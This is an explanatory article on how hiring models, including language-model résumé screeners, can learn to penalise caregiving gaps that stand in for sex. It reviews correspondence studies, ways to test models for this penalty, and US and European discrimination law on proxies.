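# Can hiring models be trained to ignore caregiving gaps and other stand-ins for protected traits?

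## How a hiring model comes to penalise caregiving

A hiring model is software that scores, ranks or selects job applicants, usually from their résumés. Employers use it mainly because they receive so many applications. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. Nobody knows precisely how many employers use such software. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional body, as reporting that about one organisation in four uses automation or AI in hiring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure of roughly 90% of employers, but qualifies it with "allegedly".

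Many résumés show a caregiving gap, a period out of paid work spent caring for a child or another relative. Employers call back applicants with such a gap less often than equally qualified applicants without one. This caregiving penalty affects mostly women, because most people who take these breaks are women. A hiring model can learn the same penalty from employers' past decisions, or from the ordinary text about work that language models are trained on.

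### Protected traits and proxies

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that the law forbids employers to base decisions on. Each jurisdiction has its own list. California's, as set out in the California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024), includes race, religious creed, disability, marital status, sex, age and veteran status, but not caregiving.

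A proxy is a feature that correlates closely enough with a protected trait to stand in for it. California's employment regulations now define the word as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", according to DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026). First names are the obvious example, since most of them reveal sex. Word choice is a much less obvious one. *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* (Frermann, Njoto and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an analysis of 2,000 CVs, women used verbs such as "assist" and "learn" significantly more often than men in the same occupation.

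A caregiving gap correlates with sex because women take far more of the leave. INE's *Module on conciliation between working life and family life* (2026), from Spain's national statistics office, covers people aged 18 to 54 who had raised a child under 15. Among them, 6.8% of the women and 0.8% of the men had taken a leave of absence on top of the leave that follows a birth. A caregiving gap on a résumé is therefore fairly strong evidence that the applicant is a woman, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of the applicant's sex, because most women in the survey took no such leave either. Whether the correlation is close enough for a court to call the gap a proxy for sex is a separate legal question.

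US law divides discrimination into two categories, both relevant here. Disparate treatment means making a decision because of a protected trait, such as rejecting an applicant for being a woman. European law calls this direct discrimination. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Its European counterpart is indirect discrimination. A rule against career gaps that applies equally to mothers and fathers may count as disparate impact.

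### A pool of 1,000 applicants

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose 500 women and 500 men have applied for similar jobs in the past, all with comparable qualifications. A caregiving gap appears on the résumés of 100 of the women and 20 of the men. The callback rate, meaning the share of applications that receive an interview invitation or another positive reply, was 15% for applicants without a gap and 5% for applicants with one, whatever their sex. (Those two rates are round numbers modelled on field experiments with fictitious applications.)

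| Group | Applicants | Callback rate | Callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a gap | 400 | 15% | 60 |
| Women with a gap | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| **All women** | **500** | **13%** | **65** |
| Men without a gap | 480 | 15% | 72 |
| Men with a gap | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| **All men** | **500** | **14.6%** | **73** |

Employers in this pool treat a woman and a man with the same résumé identically, and women still come out behind. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is the product of two numbers. One is how much more common gaps are among women (20% against 4%, so 16 points), and the other is the size of the penalty (10 points):

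(0.20 − 0.04) × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.016

If either factor falls to zero, the difference between the sexes disappears. An employer can do very little about who takes leave, so the penalty is the factor left to change.

Regulators more often look at a ratio than a difference. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, here 13 ÷ 14.6, or 0.89. A gap cuts an applicant's chances by two thirds in this pool, but 80% of the women have no gap, and their ordinary callback rate dilutes the effect. A comparison of women with men can therefore show only a small disparity while applicants with gaps do very badly.

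### Models fitted to past decisions

Some hiring models are trained on an employer's own records. Developers label past applications with the employer's decisions, then use a statistical procedure to find the weights that best reproduce those decisions. The model uses the same weights to score new applicants.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest such procedures, shows how the penalty gets in. It adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability *p* of a callback:

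log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × gap + *c* × woman

Here "gap" and "woman" are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. Fitting the model to the 1,000 applicants above gives *a* = −1.73, *b* = −1.21 and *c* = 0. The weight on sex is zero because sex made no difference once the gap was known. The large negative weight on the gap multiplies the odds of a callback by about 0.3. The model reproduces employers' callback rates exactly, including their penalty for gaps.

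Researchers call this problem label bias. The label is the outcome a model learns to predict, and it is biased when it understates the merit of some group. At the ordinary callback rate of 15%, the 120 people with gaps in the pool would have received 18 callbacks, but they received 6. Employers in effect turned two thirds of that group's deserved positive labels into negative ones.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately reproduced this process in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They took standard datasets, flipped a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, trained ordinary models without the protected trait as an input, and tested them on unaltered data. On an income dataset, they compared the shares of male and female high earners that the model correctly identified. The share was 8 percentage points higher for men with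 clean labels, 21 points higher with a fifth of the women's positive labels flipped, and 55 points higher with all of them flipped.

The damage depended on how well the other features served as proxies for the protected trait. In the income data, the remaining features identify a person's sex very accurately, so a model can apply what it learned about women without being told who is a woman. On an employment dataset whose features were poor at revealing ethnicity, flipping every positive label of the disadvantaged group raised the disparity only from 5 points to 9, which was not statistically significant. None of the datasets records hiring decisions, so these effect sizes should not be applied to résumés, but the mechanism should still hold because résumés contain many proxies.

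The same experiments are evidence against a popular remedy, collecting more data on the people a model treats badly. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data usually made little difference to fairness. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, the group fared slightly better in most of the datasets if it was left out. More résumés from carers will not help much if they are labelled with employers' biased decisions.

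Some developers train models to predict how long a new hire will stay, rather than who gets a callback, because turnover is expensive. Fabris and colleagues point out that groups who face discrimination and harassment at work tend to have shorter tenures, so such a model can score them lower. Someone who left a job to look after a parent also has a short tenure on record, and a model trained on tenure could presumably learn to give similar applicants lower scores, even if no recruiter had ever held a caregiving gap against anyone.

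The best-known failure of a trained hiring model concerns sex directly. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) recounts that Amazon abandoned an experimental résumé screener in 2018 after internal audits revealed gender bias. According to Frermann and colleagues, the system had learnt to associate being male with applicant quality.

### Language models that never saw the employer's records

The other kind of hiring model is a language-model screener, a general-purpose language model prompted or fine-tuned to score, rank or select applicants. In the simplest setup, a recruiter gives the model a job description and a résumé and asks for a score. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use these models "out-of-the-box", but they note that reliable statistics are unavailable because of business secrecy.

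Such a model has no table of past callbacks to imitate, but it can still penalise gaps. Frermann and colleagues built strong CVs for six occupations, varied the applicant's name to signal a man or a woman, and added a parental-leave gap to half of the CVs. They had ChatGPT rate each CV thirty times on a scale from 0 to 100. Men and women received equivalent scores, so an audit that only swapped names would have passed the model. But mothers and fathers with a gap both received lower scores in every occupation. This was a 2023 model and its successors may behave differently, but the result is close to the pattern in the invented pool, with no effect of sex and a clear effect of the gap.

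The source of the penalty is harder to identify than in a fitted model, because nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data and no single weight shows the penalty. It could plausibly have arisen in several ways.

The penalty may start with the training text, which presumably includes a lot of career advice, recruiters' opinion and workplace discussion that treats gaps as something to explain away. Developers then adjust the model to follow instructions and avoid offensive output, which can shift its preferences again. Castleman and colleagues found that some models favoured Black and women candidates over equally qualified others for certain jobs, including software engineering, and interpreted this as a sign of "over-alignment". A correction aimed at sex or race may leave the penalty for gaps unchanged, which would fit the ChatGPT result.

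A model can also penalise caregiving through features that accompany a gap. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 pairings of synthetic freelancer profiles with project descriptions. A weighted sum of the profile's attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, so the model behaved much like the logistic regression above, although no one had fitted it to the platform's hiring decisions. The model penalised freelancers most heavily for having too little experience or no previous activity on the platform. The profiles did not include caregiving gaps, but a person returning from several years of caregiving often has less experience than others of the same age, and would lose points for that even if the model gave the gap itself no weight.

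The employer's own wording can also affect how a model judges candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research by Sivakaminathan and Musi on job advertisements in male-dominated fields, which stressed leadership and technical expertise. ChatGPT reproduced that framing when it evaluated candidates. An advertisement that asks for an "uninterrupted record" would be a more direct example of this effect. If the employer fine-tunes the language model on its past decisions, the model can also pick up label bias.

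Findings about one language model are a poor guide to another. *Who Gets the Callback?* ran several open models on the same 332,044 Indian job advertisements, and they recommended calling back women at rates ranging from 1.4% to 87.3%. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias changed direction between model generations. An employer who switches models, or whose supplier does so without telling them, may be replacing one set of biases with another.

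A model's response to a general statement about employment gaps does not show how it would score two actual résumés, so the scoring itself needs testing. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten language models with the statement that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and all ten leaned towards agreeing. That statement is unproven, and *BiasLab* notes that no published study, to its authors' knowledge, has established whether people with gaps perform as well once hired.

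### Three things "ignore" can mean

People who want a model to ignore caregiving gaps can have quite different goals in mind.

Ignoring a caregiving gap may mean that the model does not receive it, because someone deletes the field or removes the dates from the résumé first. This is easy to verify by looking at the inputs. Ceccon and colleagues describe the equivalent policy for protected traits, called fairness through unawareness, as ineffective because other features encode the same information.

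They may mean that the score does not change when the gap changes. The natural test compares the scores of a counterfactual pair, two versions of one application that differ only in the feature under test and anything changed with it. A model can receive the gap as an input and still pass if it gives the gap no weight (*b* = 0 in the regression above). Castleman and colleagues use the term discriminant validity for the general requirement that irrelevant variables have no effect on hiring decisions.

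Removing a caregiving gap from a test application also changes something else about the applicant. If a 40-year-old has a three-year gap, her counterpart without the gap either has three more years of experience or is three years younger. If the counterpart has more experience, and experience is relevant to the job, a higher score may be legitimate. Whoever designs the comparison has to decide which counterpart counts as "the same applicant", and the size of the measured penalty depends on that choice.

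Or they may mean that people with a gap fare no worse. This is about results across the whole applicant pool, and falls under what Fabris and colleagues call outcome fairness. Employers called back 138 of the 1,000 applicants, or 13.8%. At that rate, the 120 people with gaps would receive about 17 callbacks instead of 6.

Equalising callbacks between women and men may not help women with caregiving gaps. An employer could give women and men 69 callbacks each by inviting four more women without gaps, and the 100 women with gaps would still receive five.

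In the invented pool, a model that gave no weight to the gap or to sex would also produce equal results, because the applicants are otherwise alike. Real applicants differ in other ways. If those with gaps have fewer years of experience, a model can pass every counterfactual test that holds experience fixed and still call them back less often. Raising their callback rate may then require adding points for the gap, which makes the score depend on the gap.

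The available methods have different goals. Deleting the gap from the data is meant only to change what the model receives. Training on counterfactual résumés is meant to keep the score the same with or without the gap. Telling a language model to disregard the gap has the same goal, although the model still reads it. Constraints on the model's outcomes are meant to control how a group fares and may not determine how any single applicant is treated.

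## Measuring the penalty employers impose

An employer's own records are a poor guide to how much a caregiving gap hurts an applicant's chances. People with gaps also differ from other applicants in age, experience and the jobs they apply for, and any of these could explain why they hear back less often. A correspondence study avoids this problem by using fictional applicants. Researchers write applications that differ only in employment history and randomly choose which version to send to each vacancy. With enough vacancies, the employers who receive each version are alike on average, so if callback rates differ by more than chance would explain, the employment history must be the cause.

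### What a correspondence study can and cannot show

One choice that affects the result is how many applications researchers send each employer. Schmieder, Weichselbaumer and colleagues (2024), in *Parental Leave and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, sent only one, because several equally qualified applications at once create unnatural competition and may reveal the experiment.

Researchers also have to choose which applicant without a gap to use for comparison. Schmieder and colleagues held experience equal by making applicants with a year of leave one year older. Most of the experiments below also hold experience equal, so they don't measure anything a real carer loses by having worked fewer years.

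Callback rates from different experiments are hard to compare directly because researchers define a callback differently. In the German data, 25% of applications led to an interview invitation, and 40% led to either an invitation or a request for more information.

Fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews or do the job, so the method cannot show whether the penalty grows or shrinks at later stages of hiring, and it produces no evidence about job performance. Employers also rarely explain rejections, so researchers mostly use survey experiments to find out why employers penalise gaps. Participants in these experiments rate invented applicants knowing that they are taking part in research, and their ratings may not match how they would treat real applications.

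### Penalties of a half to two thirds in the United States

The 15% and 5% callback rates in the invented pool of 1,000 applicants are close to those the sociologist Kate Weisshaar reported in her 2018 study, *From Opt Out to Blocked Out*. In 2015 and 2016 she sent fictitious résumés to openings in five professional occupations across 50 US cities. One of her summaries gives the sample as 3,374 résumés, and another as the same number of job listings. Some applicants had worked without a break, some had been laid off, and some had quit to look after their children. The last two groups had both been out of work for 18 months and differed only in the stated reason.

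| Applicant | Mothers called back | Fathers called back |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Laid off | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| Stay-at-home parent | 4.9% | 5.4% |

An applicant's chances fell by a little under 40% after a layoff and by about two thirds after a childcare break. Every applicant was a parent, including the employed ones, so having children does not by itself explain the penalty.

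Tomlin (2022), in *Maternity breaks*, found a somewhat smaller penalty for mothers applying for administrative jobs. Mothers who had taken a break to raise a child were about half as likely to get a reply as those who had kept working. According to CSU Channel Islands (2022), Tomlin's university, he and his students sent about 400 résumés to employers around Los Angeles, roughly 100 for each of four work histories. With groups that small, a few extra replies would noticeably change the ratio, so "about half" is a rough estimate.

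In Tomlin's experiment, mothers who listed "stay-at-home mother" as relevant experience did no better than mothers with an unexplained gap. Mothers who had spent the same period working as a nanny also lost about half their replies, even though they had been in paid work throughout. Employers in this experiment therefore seem to have penalised time away from office work, paid or not.

### Small or absent penalties in Britain and Germany

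The largest experiment on caregiving gaps, *Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention* (2021), found a much smaller penalty. Nicks, Hardy and colleagues applied for 9,022 British vacancies in eight roles, from warehouse operative to software engineer, between October 2019 and March 2020. The applicant was always "Sarah Smith", with nine years' experience. In the applications with a gap, she had been out of work for two and a half years.

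Of applications without a gap, 35.0% got a positive reply, compared with 32.9% of those with an unexplained gap. If employers ignored gaps, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven (p = 0.146). Adding that Sarah had left "to become a full-time mother" changed the rate by only 0.1 points.

British employers may still impose a modest penalty for gaps. With about 2,250 applications per version, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 percentage points, but it could easily have missed one of 2. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a penalty of about 4.7 points to an advantage of about 0.7. Even a 4.7-point penalty would cut Sarah's chances by only about 13%, so the data rule out a penalty as large as the American one for these applications.

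It is unclear why the results for the two countries differ so much. The mix of jobs does not obviously explain the difference, since the estimated penalty in high-skilled British roles was still only 2.7 points. Nicks and colleagues suggest that their design may have hidden part of the effect. Sarah was moving from Nottingham, and employers may have worried that she would take longer to start, or not move at all, if she still had a job there. That would have lowered the callback rate for the version without a gap.

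A fourth version of the CV, which replaced the dates of each job with the number of years worked (such as "4 years"), had the highest rate of positive replies. Its rate was 4.8 points higher than that of the CV with an unexplained gap and 2.8 points higher than that of the CV with no gap. The 2.8-point difference is of borderline statistical significance. Nicks and colleagues report a p-value of 0.051 before correcting for multiple comparisons, and the journal article on the same trial reports 0.038.

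If replacing dates with total years of experience also helps applicants who have no gap, hiding the gap cannot be the whole explanation. Online experiments in the journal article *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, by Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, suggest a simpler one, that readers underestimate experience when they have to work it out from dates. Participants read a CV showing ten years of experience. Those who saw dates later recalled 8.4 years on average, and those who saw totals recalled 9.4. Showing totals raised ratings for men and women alike, though only by about 2 points out of 100. A hiring model may not underestimate experience in this way, so deleting dates from its input could have quite different effects.

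Schmieder and colleagues studied gaps that had ended years earlier. Between September 2019 and July 2021, they sent German employers 8,244 applications from employed parents of children aged three to five. The fathers had taken zero, two or twelve months of parental leave. The mothers had taken two or twelve months; none had taken zero because German law requires a period of maternity leave.

For mothers, the length of the leave made no significant difference in any of the three occupations tested. For fathers, it mattered only among automotive technicians, the male-dominated occupation. Fathers there who had taken a year of leave were 5 percentage points less likely to be invited to an interview than fathers who had taken none, a difference significant only at the 10% level. On the broader callback measure, the difference was 8 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for it was much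 stronger.

Sex had a larger effect than leave. Mothers were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely than fathers without leave to get an interview for secretarial jobs, and 10 to 12 points less likely for automotive jobs. An employer who found a small caregiving penalty in similar records could still have a large sex disparity.

### How long the gap lasted and whether it is over

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of gap. An employer learns little from a year's leave that ended in 2017 about whether the applicant can start work next month. Nicks and colleagues describe a Swedish field experiment in which applicants who had been unemployed for nine months received about 20% fewer callbacks, while past spells of unemployment made no difference. The German results for mothers fit that pattern, but the British results do not, because Sarah's gap was both long and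 current.

The evidence on the length of gaps also comes mostly from studies of unemployment. Ghent University's *Unemployment, inactivity, and hiring chances* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of nearly 67,000 fictitious applications in seven countries. Unemployment of up to six months did not reduce callbacks and may even have helped slightly. A penalty appeared after about twelve months and grew with longer unemployment. Results vary a good deal between experiments. *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* (2015), an experiment with college-educated women applying for administrative support jobs in the United States, found no relationship between callbacks and the length of unemployment.

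Labour market conditions may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Weisshaar argues that employers with many applicants can be pickier, and stay-at-home fathers did somewhat worse in the more competitive cities in her study. The meta-analysis found the opposite for unemployment, with larger penalties where workers were scarce, perhaps because employers there have less reason to blame the economy for a spell out of work.

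### Caregiving compared with unemployment

Employers in Weisshaar's study treated childcare breaks as clearly worse than layoffs. Employers in Tomlin's study and the British trial treated childcare breaks about the same as unexplained gaps. These comparisons are slightly different, because an employer may guess that an unexplained gap in a woman's CV was for childcare.

Recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, showed the opposite pattern, penalizing unemployment more than care breaks. *Couldn't Care Less?* (D'hert, El Haj and Baert, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 260 professional recruiters each rated five invented candidates, indicating from 0 to 10 how strongly they would advise an interview. With the ratings converted to a 100-point scale, a care break of under a year lowered the score by 7.9 points compared with continuous employment, and unemployment of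 the same length lowered it by 17.5. Breaks of one to three years lowered it by a further 5.2 points, and longer ones by a further 9.0. Whether the candidate had cared for a child, a parent or a partner made no significant difference.

An earlier survey experiment, *Not a Lucky Break?* (D’hert, Lippens and Baert, 2024), produced the same ranking. In it, 163 Flemish recruiters gave 815 ratings, scoring former carers about 10 points higher than the unemployed on the interview question. Each extra month out of work lowered ratings by roughly half a point, with all types of break combined.

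The method does not seem to explain the difference, although recruiters who know they are in a study may be kinder to carers. D'hert and colleagues took some precautions against this in the 2025 experiment and also asked recruiters how other recruiters would rate the candidates. The main results held. American surveys do not show a preference for carers either. Weisshaar's survey respondents thought stay-at-home parents were less reliable and much less committed than people who had been laid off.

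Bateson (2023), in *Perceptions of pandemic resume gaps*, asked 974 American adults to pick one of three applicants for jobs in a restaurant and a hotel. They chose applicants who had worked through the pandemic 38.5% of the time, those who had been continuously unemployed 31.2%, and those who had stopped work to supervise their children's online schooling 31.5%. Choosing at random would produce 33.3%, so these figures should not be read as callback rates.

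Differences between the countries therefore seem a more likely explanation than differences in method, although nobody has run the same experiment in both countries. The meta-analysis suggests that people outside the labour force do worse than the unemployed, but its summary calls the evidence limited.

Eldercare has had much less attention in field experiments. Gaulke and Meyer (2025) registered a large American experiment, *The effect of eldercare on job search*, with 9,099 applications to 3,033 jobs. Each job receives three applicants: one continuously employed, one with a gap for eldercare, and one with an unexplained gap of the same length. The experiment is due to run until March 2027, and its registry entry gives no results.

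### Mothers compared with fathers

Employers seem to penalize an individual mother for a gap about as much as an individual father. In Weisshaar's experiment, the penalty for a childcare break was 10.4 points for mothers and 9.2 for fathers, and Kristal and colleagues report that she found no statistically significant differences by sex. The 2025 Flemish experiment found none in the interview and hiring scores, and Bateson found none either.

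The exceptions differ on which sex fared worse. Fathers did worse in the German automotive jobs. Men also scored lower in the 2024 Flemish experiment, by about 3 points, but every candidate had a career break. Without employed candidates for comparison, the experiment cannot distinguish a penalty on men's breaks from a general preference for women. In an online hiring experiment about absences for childcare, Giffin, Hoel and Jain found that employers penalised women more than men.

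A short leave can also count against a mother. In Schmieder and colleagues' experiment, mothers applying for secretarial jobs before the pandemic did 7 points better if they had taken twelve months of leave rather than two. The difference was significant only at the 10% level and disappeared once the pandemic began. They cite an earlier German experiment by Lena Hipp that found a similar result in a gender-neutral occupation. In a Czech experiment they describe, highly qualified mothers did better after a shorter leave, while less qualified mothers did better after a longer one.

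The size of the penalty also depends on which applicants are compared. Weisshaar's statistical model predicts that in a city with many job seekers, employed fathers would have a 15.7% chance of a callback and employed mothers 7.9%. Stay-at-home mothers did badly everywhere. A caregiving gap therefore appears to hurt mothers less in cities with many job seekers, but only because employers there already penalise mothers who never left work.

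Overall, the experiments support the invented pool's assumption that employers penalize women and men equally for a gap. The German results suggest that this assumption can fail in some occupations.

### Signalling and skill loss

Economists have two main explanations for why employers penalise gaps. According to the skill-loss explanation, employers think unused skills fade. The length of the gap should then matter, but the reason for it should not, unless the person was studying. According to signalling theory, employers cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, so they treat features of the résumé as clues. The reason for the gap then matters a great deal, because quitting to care for a child suggests something different about the applicant than losing a job when a company closes.

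Weisshaar's results are hard to explain by skill loss alone. Her laid-off and stay-at-home applicants had the same skills, experience and time out of work, yet the laid-off applicants received nearly twice as many callbacks. Her survey respondents considered both groups less capable than employed applicants, which may reflect worries about skills having declined, but they rated mainly the stay-at-home parents as less committed.

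D’hert and colleagues asked their 260 recruiters about these beliefs directly, again on scales from 0 to 10:

| Recruiters' perception | Care break | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | −1.12 | −1.09 |
| Commitment | −0.62 | −1.21 |
| Retention of skills | −0.47 | −1.30 |
| Warmth | +0.71 | not above the employed |

The first two columns of numbers compare each group with continuously employed candidates. Recruiters rated carers as less available, less committed and more likely to have lost skills, but not as less competent. Even their ratings of skill loss depended on the reason for the break, which a pure skill-loss theory would not predict.

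D'hert and colleagues regard availability as the most important of these concerns, but their own test of a remedy gives some reason to doubt this. Adding that a candidate was flexible or adapted well to change made recruiters see carers as more available and raised carers' scores. But it raised employed candidates' scores by a similar amount, so the gap did not shrink significantly. If worries about availability caused most of the penalty, the reassurance should have helped carers more than employed candidates.

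Schmieder and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the German data. If a long leave signalled low productivity, it should have hurt mothers and fathers alike. It hurt only fathers in a male-dominated trade, which they take as evidence that employers have norms about what men and women should do.

### Whether gaps predict job performance

None of these experiments tests whether people with caregiving gaps do worse work, and *BiasLab* reports that no known published study does either. The recruiters' ratings show only what recruiters believe. If people with these gaps did do worse work, a model that scored them lower would at least be picking up a real difference.

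Wages are an unreliable measure of productivity because employers set them and may penalise gaps when they do. In The Conversation, Weisshaar describes research with Tania Cabello-Hutt on the work histories of about 6,000 Americans. Those whose careers had the most gaps earned up to 40% less at ages 45 to 50 than those who had worked continuously. Their lower pay could reflect lower productivity, fewer good offers, or both.

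Callbacks are also a poor measure of merit. Schmieder and colleagues randomly varied the applicants' final apprenticeship grade between "good" and "satisfactory", and the better grade did not significantly raise the chance of an interview in any of the three occupations. A model trained on those decisions would have learned to give sex a lot of weight and grades very little, which reflects the employers' behavior more than who would be good at the job.

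A direct test of whether gaps reduce performance would compare the later performance of people hired with and without gaps, in the same job and with similar experience. Even that comparison could mislead if the employer demands more from applicants with gaps. Those it hires will then be an unusually strong group, and may outperform their colleagues even if gaps reduce performance on average. An employer who wants to defend a negative weight on gaps would have to account for this, and cannot do so with callback data.

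### What a model builder should test

The basic comparison is between a current gap and no gap, with total experience held equal. It should include at least one gap under six months and one well over a year, because the unemployment evidence suggests that the penalty starts somewhere in between. A past gap followed by several years of work needs a separate test.

Tests should vary the stated reason for a gap while keeping its length the same. Comparing a caregiving gap, a layoff and an unexplained gap can show whether a model penalises care in particular or any time out of work. American and Flemish results differ on which reason hurts applicants more, so there is no standard ranking for a model to match. Tests should also use both men's and women's names for each version and include several occupations, because a test limited to secretarial jobs would have missed the penalty for German fathers.

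The penalty could range from roughly nothing to a two-thirds cut in callbacks, so the sample must be large enough to detect a small effect. With separate groups of applications, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in callbacks from 15% to 5% requires about 140 applications per group, while a fall from 35% to 33% requires about 8,800 per group. Testing software is easier than testing employers because a model can score both versions of the same résumé, which removes most of the variation between applicants.

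Many models produce a score instead of a callback, so survey experiments are the closer comparison for them. Flemish recruiters scored applicants about 8 points lower out of 100 for a short care break. Whether a drop of that size loses an applicant an interview depends on the employer's cutoff and the applicant's original score. If the employer interviews everyone above 60, an applicant who would have scored 90 still gets an interview, but one who would have scored 65 does not.

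## Deciding whether the law treats a caregiving gap as a proxy

US federal law does not protect caregiver status itself, so an applicant rejected over a caregiving gap usually has to connect the gap with sex. She may have a disparate impact claim if the employer cannot justify the practice. Or she may argue that by rejecting her over the gap, the employer rejected her because of her sex. That would be disparate treatment, which is much harder for the employer to justify.

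Whether the law treats a caregiving gap as a proxy depends partly on what the résumé shows. Suppose three women each spent two years at home with their children. The first says so on her résumé, and the second leaves the two years unexplained. The third lists only how long she spent in each job, so no gap is visible, but she has less experience than most people her age. A hiring model could mark down all three for the same two years, but the law might treat each case differently.

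### Treating mothers differently from fathers

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp* (1971). In 1966 the company told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting applications from women with pre-school-age children, although it employed men who had them. Women made up 70–75% of applicants for the assembly trainee job and 75–80% of those hired, so the trial court saw no bias against women. The appeals court agreed. It described the company's rule as a "two-pronged qualification", according to the United States' *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae*. On this view, the company rejected Phillips because she was a woman with young children, not simply because she was a woman.

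The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and held that an employer may not have one hiring policy for women with young children and another for men with young children. Lawyers call this sex-plus discrimination, because the employer treats people worse for their sex combined with another characteristic. A model that marked down mothers but not fathers for a childcare break would fall under the same rule, and the employer could not defend itself by pointing out that it hires plenty of women. The rule also protects men, so the German automotive employers who seemed to penalise only fathers for a year of leave would have been vulnerable to such a claim in the United States.

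The justices did leave the company a possible defence. They sent the case back to the lower court because family obligations might be "demonstrably more relevant to job performance for a woman than for a man". Justice Thurgood Marshall objected. He wrote that an employer could hold all parents to the same performance standards, but could not turn mothers away because most of them had responsibilities that interfered with work. By Marshall's standard, an employer could not defend a model that scored mothers lower, even if its prediction about the average mother were accurate.

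Soparkar (2024), in *Facilitating Future Workforce Participation for Stay-at-Home Parents*, argues that *Phillips* does little for parents returning to work. Employers penalise stay-at-home mothers and fathers alike, as Weisshaar's experiment found, so neither group can show that the employer treated the other sex better. Soparkar cites *Bass v. Chemical Banking Corp.* (1996), where the court ruled that a married mother who lost a position to an unmarried woman without children could not claim sex discrimination. On one reading of the sex-plus doctrine, the second characteristic must be a fundamental right or something a person cannot change, which would cover being a parent but not choosing to stay at home.

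Other courts have been more receptive when managers voiced assumptions about mothers. In *Chadwick v. WellPoint* (2009), a woman with four children lost a promotion to another woman. A federal appeals court let her case go to trial because her supervisors' remarks could show that they expected a mother to neglect her work. A regression weight contains no such remarks, though a language-model screener that explains its scores in writing might produce them.

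### Features that only correlate with a protected trait

Women account for most caregiving gaps, but US courts require more than a correlation to find disparate treatment. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993). Hazen Paper fired Walter Biggins at 62, apparently a few weeks before he had worked long enough to secure his pension. His replacement was 35, and a jury awarded Biggins $565,000, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

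People with many years of service tend to be older, but the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that years of service are "analytically distinct" from age, because a young employee may have spent a whole career at one company and an older one may have just joined. An employer whose only motive is to avoid paying a pension is not acting on the stereotypes about older workers that the law was meant to combat. The case concerned the federal age discrimination law, but the sex discrimination law uses the same phrase, "because of".

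A caregiving gap is distinct from sex in the same way. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, a sixth of the people with a gap were men, and four in five women had no gap. An employer that really objects to time out of work, whoever took it, is basing its decision on the gap rather than on sex.

Whether a caregiving gap counts as a proxy can depend on the employer's purpose. *Hazen Paper* left open the possibility that an employer uses pension status as a proxy for age if it targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are older. By the same logic, an employer that screened out applicants with caregiving gaps to hire fewer women would be discriminating by sex. The applicant has to prove that purpose. In *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that age must have "actually motivated" the decision, and it upheld a pension scheme by five votes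 to four even though eligibility depended partly on age.

When a feature and a protected trait are almost the same thing, courts have also found discrimination without looking for a hidden purpose. Hawaii once let only descendants of the islands' pre-1778 inhabitants vote for the trustees of a state agency. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court treated ancestry as a proxy for race. In *Pacific Shores Properties v. Newport Beach* (2013), a federal appeals court gave grey hair as an example of a feature that fits age closely enough to count as a proxy for it.

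In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court asked whether the employer would have acted differently if the employee's sex had been different. An employer that fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, has taken sex into account. A hiring model is easy to test the same way, by changing the applicant from a woman to a man while keeping the two years of childcare on the résumé. If the score stays the same, as it did in Frermann and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, *Bostock* does not support her claim of sex discrimination.

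### Pension age and pregnancy in British and European law

British and European courts put less weight on the employer's purpose. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but only he had to pay, because women then reached pension age at 60 and men at 65. The council meant to help pensioners, not to favour women, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination by three votes to two because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex. The pension-age rule set a different threshold for each sex, unlike the pension status in *Hazen Paper*, which a worker of any age could have.

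The European Court of Justice reached a similar result on pregnancy. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch employer refused to hire a pregnant woman because of the cost of her absence. The Court held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though all the other candidates were women, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), but Congress overruled it two years later by adding pregnancy and childbirth to the legal definition of sex.

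Penalizing an applicant for maternity leave is therefore close to penalizing her for being a woman. The protection weakens once the leave ends. On the same day as *Dekker*, the Court decided in *Hertz* that an employer could dismiss a woman for sick leave taken after her maternity leave, even if pregnancy caused the illness, as long as it would dismiss a man for the same amount of absence. A woman who took a few months of maternity leave and then spent two years at home with her children could probably claim direct discrimination only for the maternity leave, because men can also stay at home with children.

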